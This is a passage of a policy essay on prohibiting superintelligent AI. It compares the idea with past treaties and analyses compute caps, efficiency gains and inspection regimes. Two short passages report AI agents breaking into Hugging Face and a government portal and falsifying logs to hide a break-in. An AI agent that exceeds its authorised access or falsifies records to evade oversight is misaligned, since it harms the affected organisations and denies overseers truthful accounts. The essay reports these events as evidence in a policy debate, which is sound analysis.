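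Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, relies on a similar list in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cites a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention to show that governments can agree on contentious subjects in difficult times. The treaties support that modest claim, although neither was preemptive. He also makes the stronger claim that Britain regulated IVF in the 1990s before the technology had fully materialised. But the first IVF baby was born in England in 1978, twelve years before Parliament passed its embryology act, and the act licensed IVF instead of prohibiting it.

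Hunt also credits Britain with a central role in the landmine treaty, but Canada and Norway did more to create it. Britain's support was useful, but it backed a complete ban only after a change of government in May 1997, when the process was well under way. This history matters because Hunt wants Britain to lead on superintelligence.

In his RUSI commentary, Des Browne contrasts AI research with the first atomic test. Some Manhattan Project scientists had worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that AI researchers have no comparable calculation to reassure them. His history is broadly right, but the test is a precedent for checking a danger before an experiment rather than for a ban, which nobody was proposing. The scientists made their decision in secret during a war.

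In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that signatories might have to use force against a country that kept trying to build superintelligence, and they cite the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes show that governments sometimes attack a technology programme in another country, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The countries most able to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons, so attacking them would be far riskier.

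Miotti relies less on old treaties. He expects a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use Western control over advanced chips to deter everyone else. He also believes governments can move very quickly once they understand the risk, citing parliamentarians who demanded a ban within three days of a public warning. Earlier campaigns suggest that treaties take much longer. Even the ban on blinding lasers, which required armies to give up little, took nine years from the start of the successful campaign.

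### The Baruch Plan

The stakes of a superintelligence ban are closer to those of the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In January of that year, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons. In March, advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone could not enforce a ban, because uranium mines and reactors could serve both peaceful and military purposes. They proposed an international authority that would own or manage all the dangerous stages of producing atomic energy. Inspectors would not have to judge a government's intentions, since any unauthorised national plant would be a violation.

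Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a version of this plan on 14 June. He added that violators must face certain punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to avoid it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order. Governments would outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months before working out the controls. The veto would remain.

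In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan made no progress in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

It is unclear whether a better American offer would have succeeded. Baruch's attack on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may never have been willing to stop it.

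A superintelligence agreement would avoid part of this problem. Nobody has a superintelligence to surrender, so the United States and China could stop at the same time, whereas the Soviet Union had to trust the Americans to give up a weapon they already owned. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with an executive council of only those two countries. Presumably neither could outvote the other, which removes the Soviet objection to majority decisions but makes it hard to punish either country.

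Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing nuclear proliferation. The measures that limited proliferation came after an attempted ban had failed, and they left nine countries with nuclear weapons. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, a superintelligence ban with nine exceptions would be a complete failure.

### The case against the analogy

Critics can argue from this history that states have never banned in advance a technology they expected to bring decisive military and economic power. The sample is small, since few technologies have promised so much, but the failures to control bombing and the atomic bomb both fit the argument. Trump treated superintelligence as a prize when he told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Advocates do not answer the critics' argument by citing lasers or landmines, because the preemptive bans that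 held mostly covered things governments could do without.

Critics also dispute the danger. An article in Persuasion, an online magazine, answers Miotti's call for a treaty by arguing that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses, and a ban might block both. The writer, who has worked in computing almost since its beginnings, thinks intelligence is too varied to measure on one scale, so it makes little sense to say that machines will exceed ours. He compares self-improving programs to the successive programming languages that have made coding easier, and expects any improvement to level off, as most processes do.

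The point about benefits is the strongest of these. A prohibition would leave existing AI in use, but nobody can show in advance which cures would have needed a more powerful system. The argument about levelling off is weaker, because AI could far surpass human ability before it stopped improving. The writer also says people can now inspect a chatbot's reasoning as it works, but that reassurance looks doubtful after OpenAI's agents tried in the summer of 2026 to hide a break-in by falsifying logs.

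Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. In the earlier two-state model, a government's estimate of the probability of catastrophe could determine whether it preferred to build superintelligence.

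Another objection is that firms and investors already depend on AI progress. Scher compares the CFC market, worth about $10 billion when governments acted, with the $4 trillion stock-market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. But the CFC figure is for one year's sales, and Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025 were about $130 billion, so a fairer ratio is about thirteen to one. The objection still holds, because Nvidia is only one company and CFC makers had something else to sell.

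### How advocates reply

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who expect a country to cheat underestimate the danger. In their view, these critics imagine a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is so much more likely than this that a leader who understood the odds would want the treaty in order to survive. Scher similarly says that superintelligence would be self-destructive in a way nuclear weapons are not. This is the best reason to expect that superintelligence could be an exception to the historical pattern. It explains why governments that believed this would accept a ban, but not how they would come to believe it.

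Advocates of a prohibition hope that accidents will persuade governments. Campaigners against blinding lasers had to use photographs of soldiers gassed in an earlier war, but advocates of a superintelligence ban can cite events from 2026. In July nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another "warning shot".

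Governments responded mostly with measures milder than a ban. On 21 September Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Even the Future of Life Institute's reply that week (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*) asked for licences, legal liability and a halt to AI that improves itself, without repeating the demand for a ban on superintelligence. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers also took limited steps, setting up a hotline and banning most nuclear tests the following year, but they kept building weapons. Hiroshima, a far greater shock than any AI incident so far, did not produce a ban on nuclear weapons either.

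The advocates' third reply is that some people building AI want restraint. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Such support from developers is unusual. Norinco did not ask governments to restrict its laser, and mine manufacturers did not campaign for the landmine treaty.

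It makes the usual argument about lobbying less certain, because a company that fears its rivals might accept a rule that binds them all. But Hassabis's condition also stops governments from acting alone. The chief executives who called for pacing did not ask for a prohibition either. They could support slower progress and still intend to build superintelligence, and Miotti and the companies disagree about whether to build it.

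## Defining a forbidden capability inside a working industry

A blinding laser was a separate product that an army could stop buying. Superintelligence would be a later model in a line of AI systems that companies already sell, and they would probably build it with the same chips, data centres and staff. A prohibition would therefore have to stop a working industry from developing its products beyond a certain point.

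Forbidding a capability inside a working industry makes the drafting harder. The limit has to be measurable, so that companies know when to stop and inspectors can tell whether they have. It also has to be well below the dangerous level, because nobody knows exactly where that level is. Governments then have to defend the limit for years against firms whose revenue depends on exceeding it. They have set limits of this kind before, on warships, nuclear tests, embryo research and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

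### Battleships by the ton

In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build battleships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The navies scrapped dozens of ships, some of them still under construction, and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years.

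Tonnage was a practical measure because battleships are too big to hide. The treaty also defined it precisely, as the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel. Even so, some governments cheated. When an Italian cruiser put in at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found it was well over its declared weight.

The gaps in the Washington treaty's limits were a larger problem. Cruisers of up to 10,000 tons did not count towards the totals, so navies competed to build cruisers of about that size until another treaty restricted them in 1930. The Washington treaty also let the United States and Japan turn unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Its limit on battleships helped to move money and talent into carriers, which made battleships obsolete. One of the converted ships, the *Akagi*, was the flagship of the Japanese force that attacked Pearl Harbor.

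Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The treaty saved its members a great deal of money for nearly fifteen years, but it lasted only as long as Japan accepted a smaller navy than its rivals.

### A ceiling on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, forbade underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Critics complained that the ceiling was too high to hamper weapons designers. American engineers later produced the W88, a submarine missile warhead with an estimated yield of 475 kilotons, by testing below the limit and calculating the rest. AI developers similarly use small training runs to predict the results of much larger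 ones. A cap on size therefore doesn't stop people from learning about weapons or models that exceed it.

Compliance with the limit was also hard to check. Seismologists estimate the power of an underground explosion from the strength of the shock it sends through the Earth, but that strength also depends on the local rock. The hard rock at the main Soviet test site carried shocks better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked larger from a distance than they were. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the evidence was consistent with compliance.

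In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later they agreed on better measurements. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, although both governments had said since 1976 that they would respect the ceiling. They had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. A limit on AI could include the same tolerance only if a system slightly above the limit would still be safe.

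### Fourteen days

Britain's 1990 embryology act forbids scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had recommended the limit in 1984. At about that age a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo normally can no longer split into twins. The limit was a compromise between people who think embryo research is wrong from the first day and people who see no harm in continuing past the fourteenth. It was easy to count and tied to a visible change in the embryo.

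For a quarter of a century the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists, since they could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept them alive for 12 or 13 days, then ended the experiments to stay within the limit. Pressure to change it soon followed. The International Society for Stem Cell Research replaced its own flat prohibition with case-by-case review in 2021, and in November 2024 Britain's embryology regulator recommended extending the legal limit to 28 days. Researchers want to study the third and fourth weeks because some miscarriages and birth defects begin then.

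Scientists can also now grow stem cells into structures that resemble embryos about two weeks old, without fertilising an egg. The 14-day limit does not cover these structures. British researchers wrote a voluntary code for such work in 2024.

The embryo limit has a better record than the naval treaty. Laboratories obeyed it when it began to constrain their work, and scientists who want to change it have argued their case in public. But it shows that early support for a limit may not last. AI companies might accept a cap they do not expect to reach for several years, then ask governments to raise it once they get close.

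### Chemical companies that changed sides

The 1987 ozone treaty limited products that companies were selling in large quantities. Governments first had to measure very different chemicals on one scale. They rated each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with a common CFC, then multiplied that rating by the tonnes a country produced. One tonne of halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, counted as ten. Each country could then decide which chemicals to give up first.

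DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had fought regulation for years. In 1986 it supported an international limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Scientific evidence was one reason, as the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had become public in 1985. Another was commercial. DuPont's substitutes cost more to make, so few customers would buy them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. Once governments restricted CFCs, a company with a good substitute could earn more. British and French producers resisted limits for longer.

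AI has no obvious equivalent. A company with popular products might gain from a cap, because it could keep selling its existing models without paying to train bigger ones, and its competitors could not overtake it. But the industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the press release for the Sanders–Casar bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and investors have presumably paid for much more than today's products. Chip makers would lose orders, too. Customers would have to do without the more capable AI they had been expecting, whereas people could still buy refrigerators made without CFCs.

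The ozone treaty's procedure for tightening its limits is also relevant to AI. Its members review the science at least every four years and can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the decision binds all members without new ratification. Members could therefore tighten the limits as evidence accumulated and substitutes improved.

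### How the legal texts describe superintelligence

The sponsors of the American bill narrowed their definition during September 2026. A summary from 3 September, quoted by MeriTalk, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition covered only systems that exceeded human performance "across most domains".

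An AI that only equalled people at many kinds of office work could have been banned under the earlier test. The later test is stricter, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a domain and which humans to compare the system with. A system may know more chemistry than the average adult but less than a chemist. The Future of Life Institute's Statement avoids that ambiguity by describing AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly everything. But a system might become uncontrollable long before it met that description, so it may be a poor legal limit.

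The bill also defines AI as superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. This test addresses the danger directly and would apply to a system that was brilliant at hacking but poor at most other things. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, and experts would disagree about the inference.

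The sponsors therefore added two limits on systems short of superintelligence. One is a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including, according to Roll Call, the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The other is the temporary pause, which covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a measure called training compute), according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

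Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas it can discover a model's abilities only by building the model. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. But compute is only a proxy for danger, as tonnage was for naval power, and the texts that use it set different thresholds.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggested a worldwide limit of 10²⁴ operations for everyone except a single international laboratory. Governments would at first enforce it through cloud-computing companies, which already track their customers' usage. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the same upper limit and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² operations upwards. It would also allow groups of advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia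 H100s (about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) only in monitored facilities. The ozone treaty similarly counts gases in equivalents of one CFC.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets a much looser threshold. The bill would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI, and it applies above 10²⁶ operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

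| Text | Compute limit (operations) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC proposal, 2023 | 10²⁴ | Only one international laboratory may train larger systems |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Federal evaluation |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, 2025 | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, 2025 | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train larger systems |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | 10²⁵ | Pause until a new department has set rules |

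Among the limits of 10²⁴ operations or more, the highest is a hundred times the lowest, and existing models fall in between. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Their draft treaty would forbid training another model on that scale, while the pause in the American bill would not cover it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and guessing too high could be disastrous. That reasoning is sound if the danger is as great as they think, but the treaty would restrict the kind of work that produced models people already use without catastrophe.

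### The objection that the bill bans existing AI

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories are developing today. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six precursor traits, including for a company's internal use. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In their own press release, the sponsors claimed that models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by getting around restrictions, which is another of the six traits.

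The bill's wording gives Schlangen a strong case. As he points out, the bill qualifies "accelerate" with "greatly" but does not qualify "automate". A program that automated a single routine step in AI research might be enough to meet the definition. Still, a press release doesn't prove what the models can do, and a court could interpret the bill more narrowly than its sponsors described it in their publicity.

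Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a developer who went ahead knowing that a forbidden trait might emerge could be prosecuted. The sponsors have the better argument here, because a recklessness standard, unlike the purpose test in the germ weapons treaty, could cover someone who built a dangerous AI with good intentions. The standard would still be fairer if the government first published tests for each trait, so that developers knew what to look for.

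The sponsors could answer the main objection by saying that they mean to stop some current work. Casar said in the press release that the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", but he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. A developer might be able to remove a forbidden capability and keep the rest of the model, since the new department would supervise such removals, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

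That could work for a specialised skill like designing viruses. It is less likely to work for AI research, which is mostly writing code, running experiments and reading the results. An AI that does these things well for a bank or a drug company can also do them for an AI laboratory. Removing the ability would therefore probably spoil a product that many businesses use.

Casar's phrase "instead of humans" suggests a narrower rule, which would ban only systems that carry out the whole process of improving AI without people. Such a rule would protect ordinary programming tools, but it would also let companies automate most of the work and so get closer to the danger. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He would still have to decide how much automation to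 allow.

Governments could also measure the trait before banning it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would track how well the most advanced systems can do AI research by themselves, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office. Such records could give a later ban a firmer basis, but collecting them would take time, during which companies could keep improving the capability.

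### How a compute cap wears away

A compute cap avoids most of these arguments about words, but it weakens with age. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, so that after one year a developer needs only 1/*g* of the original compute to get the same result. After *t* years, a fixed cap *C* permits a model as capable as one that would have taken

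*C* × *g*^*t*

operations when the cap began. If *g* is 3, the cap has in effect grown 27 times looser after three years. If *g* is 6, it has grown 216 times looser.

The best-known estimate of *g* comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a *g* of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that *g* had reached about 4. A *g* of 6 is higher than these estimates, but not by much.

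The table applies several values to a cap of 10²⁴ operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | What the cap permits after three years, in the original terms | Years until the cap is ten times looser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 |

If *g* is 3, someone obeying the 10²⁴ limit could build the equivalent of a 10²⁵ model after just over two years. Starting with a cap ten times lower would delay this by only the same two years. Over a twenty-year halt, a *g* of 3 would loosen the cap by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Progress would probably slow well before then, but no fixed cap could be expected to last that long.

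The formula may exaggerate the problem. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the efficiency gains since 2012 came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly. A cap would keep developers at smaller scales and prevent the large experiments they use to test new methods. Efficiency might then improve more slowly than it does today.

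Other evidence suggests the problem could be worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research, according to Reason. The estimate covers general progress, not *g* itself, but AI that helps design better training methods could also raise *g*. A training cap also doesn't limit improvements made after training, when developers can get better results from a model by giving it more computing time for each question or connecting it to better tools.

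The limit on chips weakens in the same way. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a group with 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. After three years at a *g* of 3, the group could train an equally capable model on the same chips in 27 days. At a *g* of 6, it would take a little over three days. In neither case would the group need a monitored facility.

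### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that better methods undermine a compute cap, and propose lowering it over time. To hold capability steady, governments would have to divide the cap by *g* every year. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ would fall to 3.7 × 10²² if *g* were 3, or to 4.6 × 10²¹ if *g* were 6. The second figure is less than half the level at which the 2025 draft would require any approval.

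The first cap would affect a few large companies, but as it fell it would reach university departments, hospitals and small firms, most of which have no interest in superintelligence. The chip limit would also have to shrink. At a *g* of 3, an allowance of 16 chips would have to drop to less than one chip within three years to permit no more than before, so governments would have to regulate single processors costing around $30,000. Owners would lobby against each reduction because their legally purchased equipment would become useless for training.

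Governments would also need a way to agree on the reductions. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to the thresholds after their treaty takes effect. But if the United States and China could each veto a change, a government whose companies benefited from better methods could keep the cap where it was. The ozone treaty's voting rule would get around this, though neither power is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI. It might be better for the cap to fall automatically every year unless both governments agreed to stop it. A country that wanted to delay would then have to persuade the other. But the schedule would need a forecast of *g*, which could easily be wrong.

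The alternative is to slow the improvement. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes AI training more effective or that could defeat the treaty's monitoring. If such rules cut *g* from 3 to 1.3, the cap would be only about 2.2 times looser after three years. After twenty years it would be 190 times looser, so the cap would still have to be lowered, but later.

Limits on research would affect some people who do not want to build stronger AI. More efficient training also saves electricity and money in weather forecasting and drug discovery. Harmless and dangerous research overlap here, as they did in weather modification, because a method that makes a small model cheaper to train can often do the same for a large one. Enforcing the limits could also mean punishing people for publishing mathematics, and a First Amendment challenge would be almost certain in the United States.

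Safety research has the same difficulty. Hausenloy and colleagues want their international laboratory to look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller, more predictable models. They admit that anyone who obtained these methods could use them to make the largest models much more capable. The laboratory would therefore have to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. That would slow the work meant to make superintelligence safe, and so prolong the ban.

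## Detecting violations when the technology has ordinary uses

A training cap or a list of banned capabilities sets a limit for developers, but rival governments also need to know whether developers are obeying it. Most earlier bans had no inspectors, usually because a country would have gained very little by cheating in secret. A nuclear launcher hidden on the seabed would have added almost nothing to a fleet of missile submarines. A secret stock of blinding lasers would have been useful only in battle, where the victims' injuries would have raised suspicion.

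Scharre and Lamberth write that countries need enough transparency to reassure one another, and that ordinary intelligence work can sometimes provide it. They think formal inspections may be necessary for weapons that a state can develop in secret, such as chemical and nuclear ones. A state could also develop superintelligence in secret, and would expect to gain far more from it than from those weapons.

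### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a state gains *a* if it cheats and nobody notices. If others catch it in time, they stop the project and impose a penalty *F*. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating does not pay when

(1 − *p*)*a* < *pF*.

The left side is the average gain from cheating and the right side is the average penalty. The inequality holds when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *F*). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the chance of detection must exceed 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, the state can expect a gain of 7 and a penalty of 9, so it does better to comply. The table keeps the penalty at 30 and changes the gain.

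| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

Governments could make up for poor detection with harsher penalties, but only up to a point. The United States or China might expect to gain much more from superintelligence than it would lose from sanctions, and an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

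Inspectors also have to find a secret project before it succeeds, because a government with a working superintelligence might be able to ignore any penalty. Suppose their chance of finding the project is the same every month. To have a 97 per cent chance of finding a two-year project before it ends, they need a chance of about 14 per cent a month. For a six-month project, they need about 45 per cent a month. If other governments need three months to respond, inspectors have to find the six-month project in its first three months, which raises the monthly figure to about 69 per cent.

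Even a government too afraid of losing control of superintelligence to build it would have to accept checks, because its rivals could not be sure that it had this fear.

### Inspectors who see too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from a similar condition and ask why states don't simply admit enough inspectors to satisfy it. In their model, if inspection had no side effects, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because a rival would learn of any breach at once and could start its own programme as early as it would have without a treaty. This assumes that complying with the treaty has not left the rival less able to respond. In AI, a state that kept more chips or better researchers during the ban could still win a race that both restarted on the same day.

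Some argue that the obstacle to a deal is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying, and their visits may also show an enemy what to attack. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams, so he may have feared that inspections would put him in danger. He may also have doubted that the United States would ever lift its sanctions, which would have left him little to gain from cooperating. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded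 in 2003.

The theory also fits the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, whose limits needed no inspectors because spies and newspapers could count battleships. Limits on armies and aircraft did require inspectors, but Britain refused to admit them. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level".

The two sides can sometimes design an inspection that reveals less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty instead used a sensor at the exit of a missile factory, which showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked.

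Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share makes the cases important, but it does not prove that fear of inspection caused most of the spending.

### Technologies that look alike and are everywhere

Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked which technologies make this problem worst. In their theory, a state needs closer inspection when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If armed forces and the economy both use the technology widely, inspectors may also stumble on many unrelated secrets. Agreement should be hardest when both conditions hold.

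They tested this on 24 military technologies and found almost no arms control agreements on those that are widespread and hard to sort into peaceful and military uses, such as drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites. The one exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Nuclear technology is also hard to sort, but it is confined to a few specialised plants, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's defences. In 1967 West Germany worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets from its reactors, but did not mention any wider military risk.

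The two theories differ on why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but capped missile launchers without inspections in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The later theory stresses that the missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the 1970s it kept missiles in silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known centres. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, which suggests that better pictures alone would not have been enough.

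The two researchers rated each technology themselves and knew which talks had failed, which weakens their evidence. But their theory also explains the kind of monitoring that states accepted, so it is harder to dismiss as hindsight.

It puts AI in the worst group because any sign of military purpose would probably be inside the software, and because AI is spreading through both armies and industries. On this view, governments might do better to restrict harmful behaviour that others can observe, even though they could respond only after the damage was done. This approach would not help against superintelligence if the first failure were irreversible.

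However, a superintelligence ban would forbid both civilian and military projects, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would look for a large training run, whose size is easier to measure than its purpose. Inspections could still expose confidential information, because the same data centre might hold a company's trade secrets, its customers' records and software for the armed forces.

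### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most developed attempt to verify a ban within a civilian industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in dyes and inks but can be converted into mustard gas in one step. The convention's inspectorate, the OPCW, therefore needs to know what factories make and in what quantities.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their weapons and the plants that handle chemicals on three lists, which are ranked by danger and commercial use. They also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because a factory could switch its production. Inspectors visit a selection of plants and compare the equipment and records with the declaration. The OPCW used to plan 241 industrial inspections a year, but planned 200 in both 2024 and 2025, including 130 each year at plants making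 unlisted chemicals. Companies accepted inspections partly because they had helped shape the rules, which limit what inspectors may see.

Any member that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused country cannot veto the inspection, and the OPCW's governing council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for less confrontational missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in 2018 instead of bombing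 Syrian sites. Governments are probably reluctant partly because a search that finds nothing may seem to clear a guilty government. Some members are also unprepared. As of May 2025, 51 had not said where inspectors should enter their country.

The convention has been much more successful with weapons that governments admitted having than with weapons they hid. Governments declared 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and the United States destroyed the last of that stockpile in July 2023.

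Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and declared 26 sites. The OPCW has reason to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Inspectors questioned the declaration for years, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, but nobody could make Bashar al-Assad open the remaining sites. Inspectors got in only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024 and the new government cooperated. By the end of 2025 they had visited 23 sites, Syria's delegate said in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had hidden. Syria destroyed 42 munitions in August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth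 and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

Russia's case shows that detection does not deter violations unless the penalty is large enough. Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention. Russia denies the charges. Laboratories identified the nerve agent in both poisonings, so the chance of detection was high, but the penalty was modest. In November 2025 Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's council, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The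 European Union's chemical weapons sanctions, which cover offenders from any country, apply to only 25 people and six companies. Russia is already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, so it has little to fear from a few more.

### What the 2025 draft agreement would monitor

Scher and colleagues propose that governments track new AI chips from the factory, find the ones already sold, and put all large groups of them under inspection. They also propose restricting research. Outsiders can observe some of the regulated activities much more easily than others.

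| Activity | What outsiders could see | What would be hard to see |
|---|---|---|
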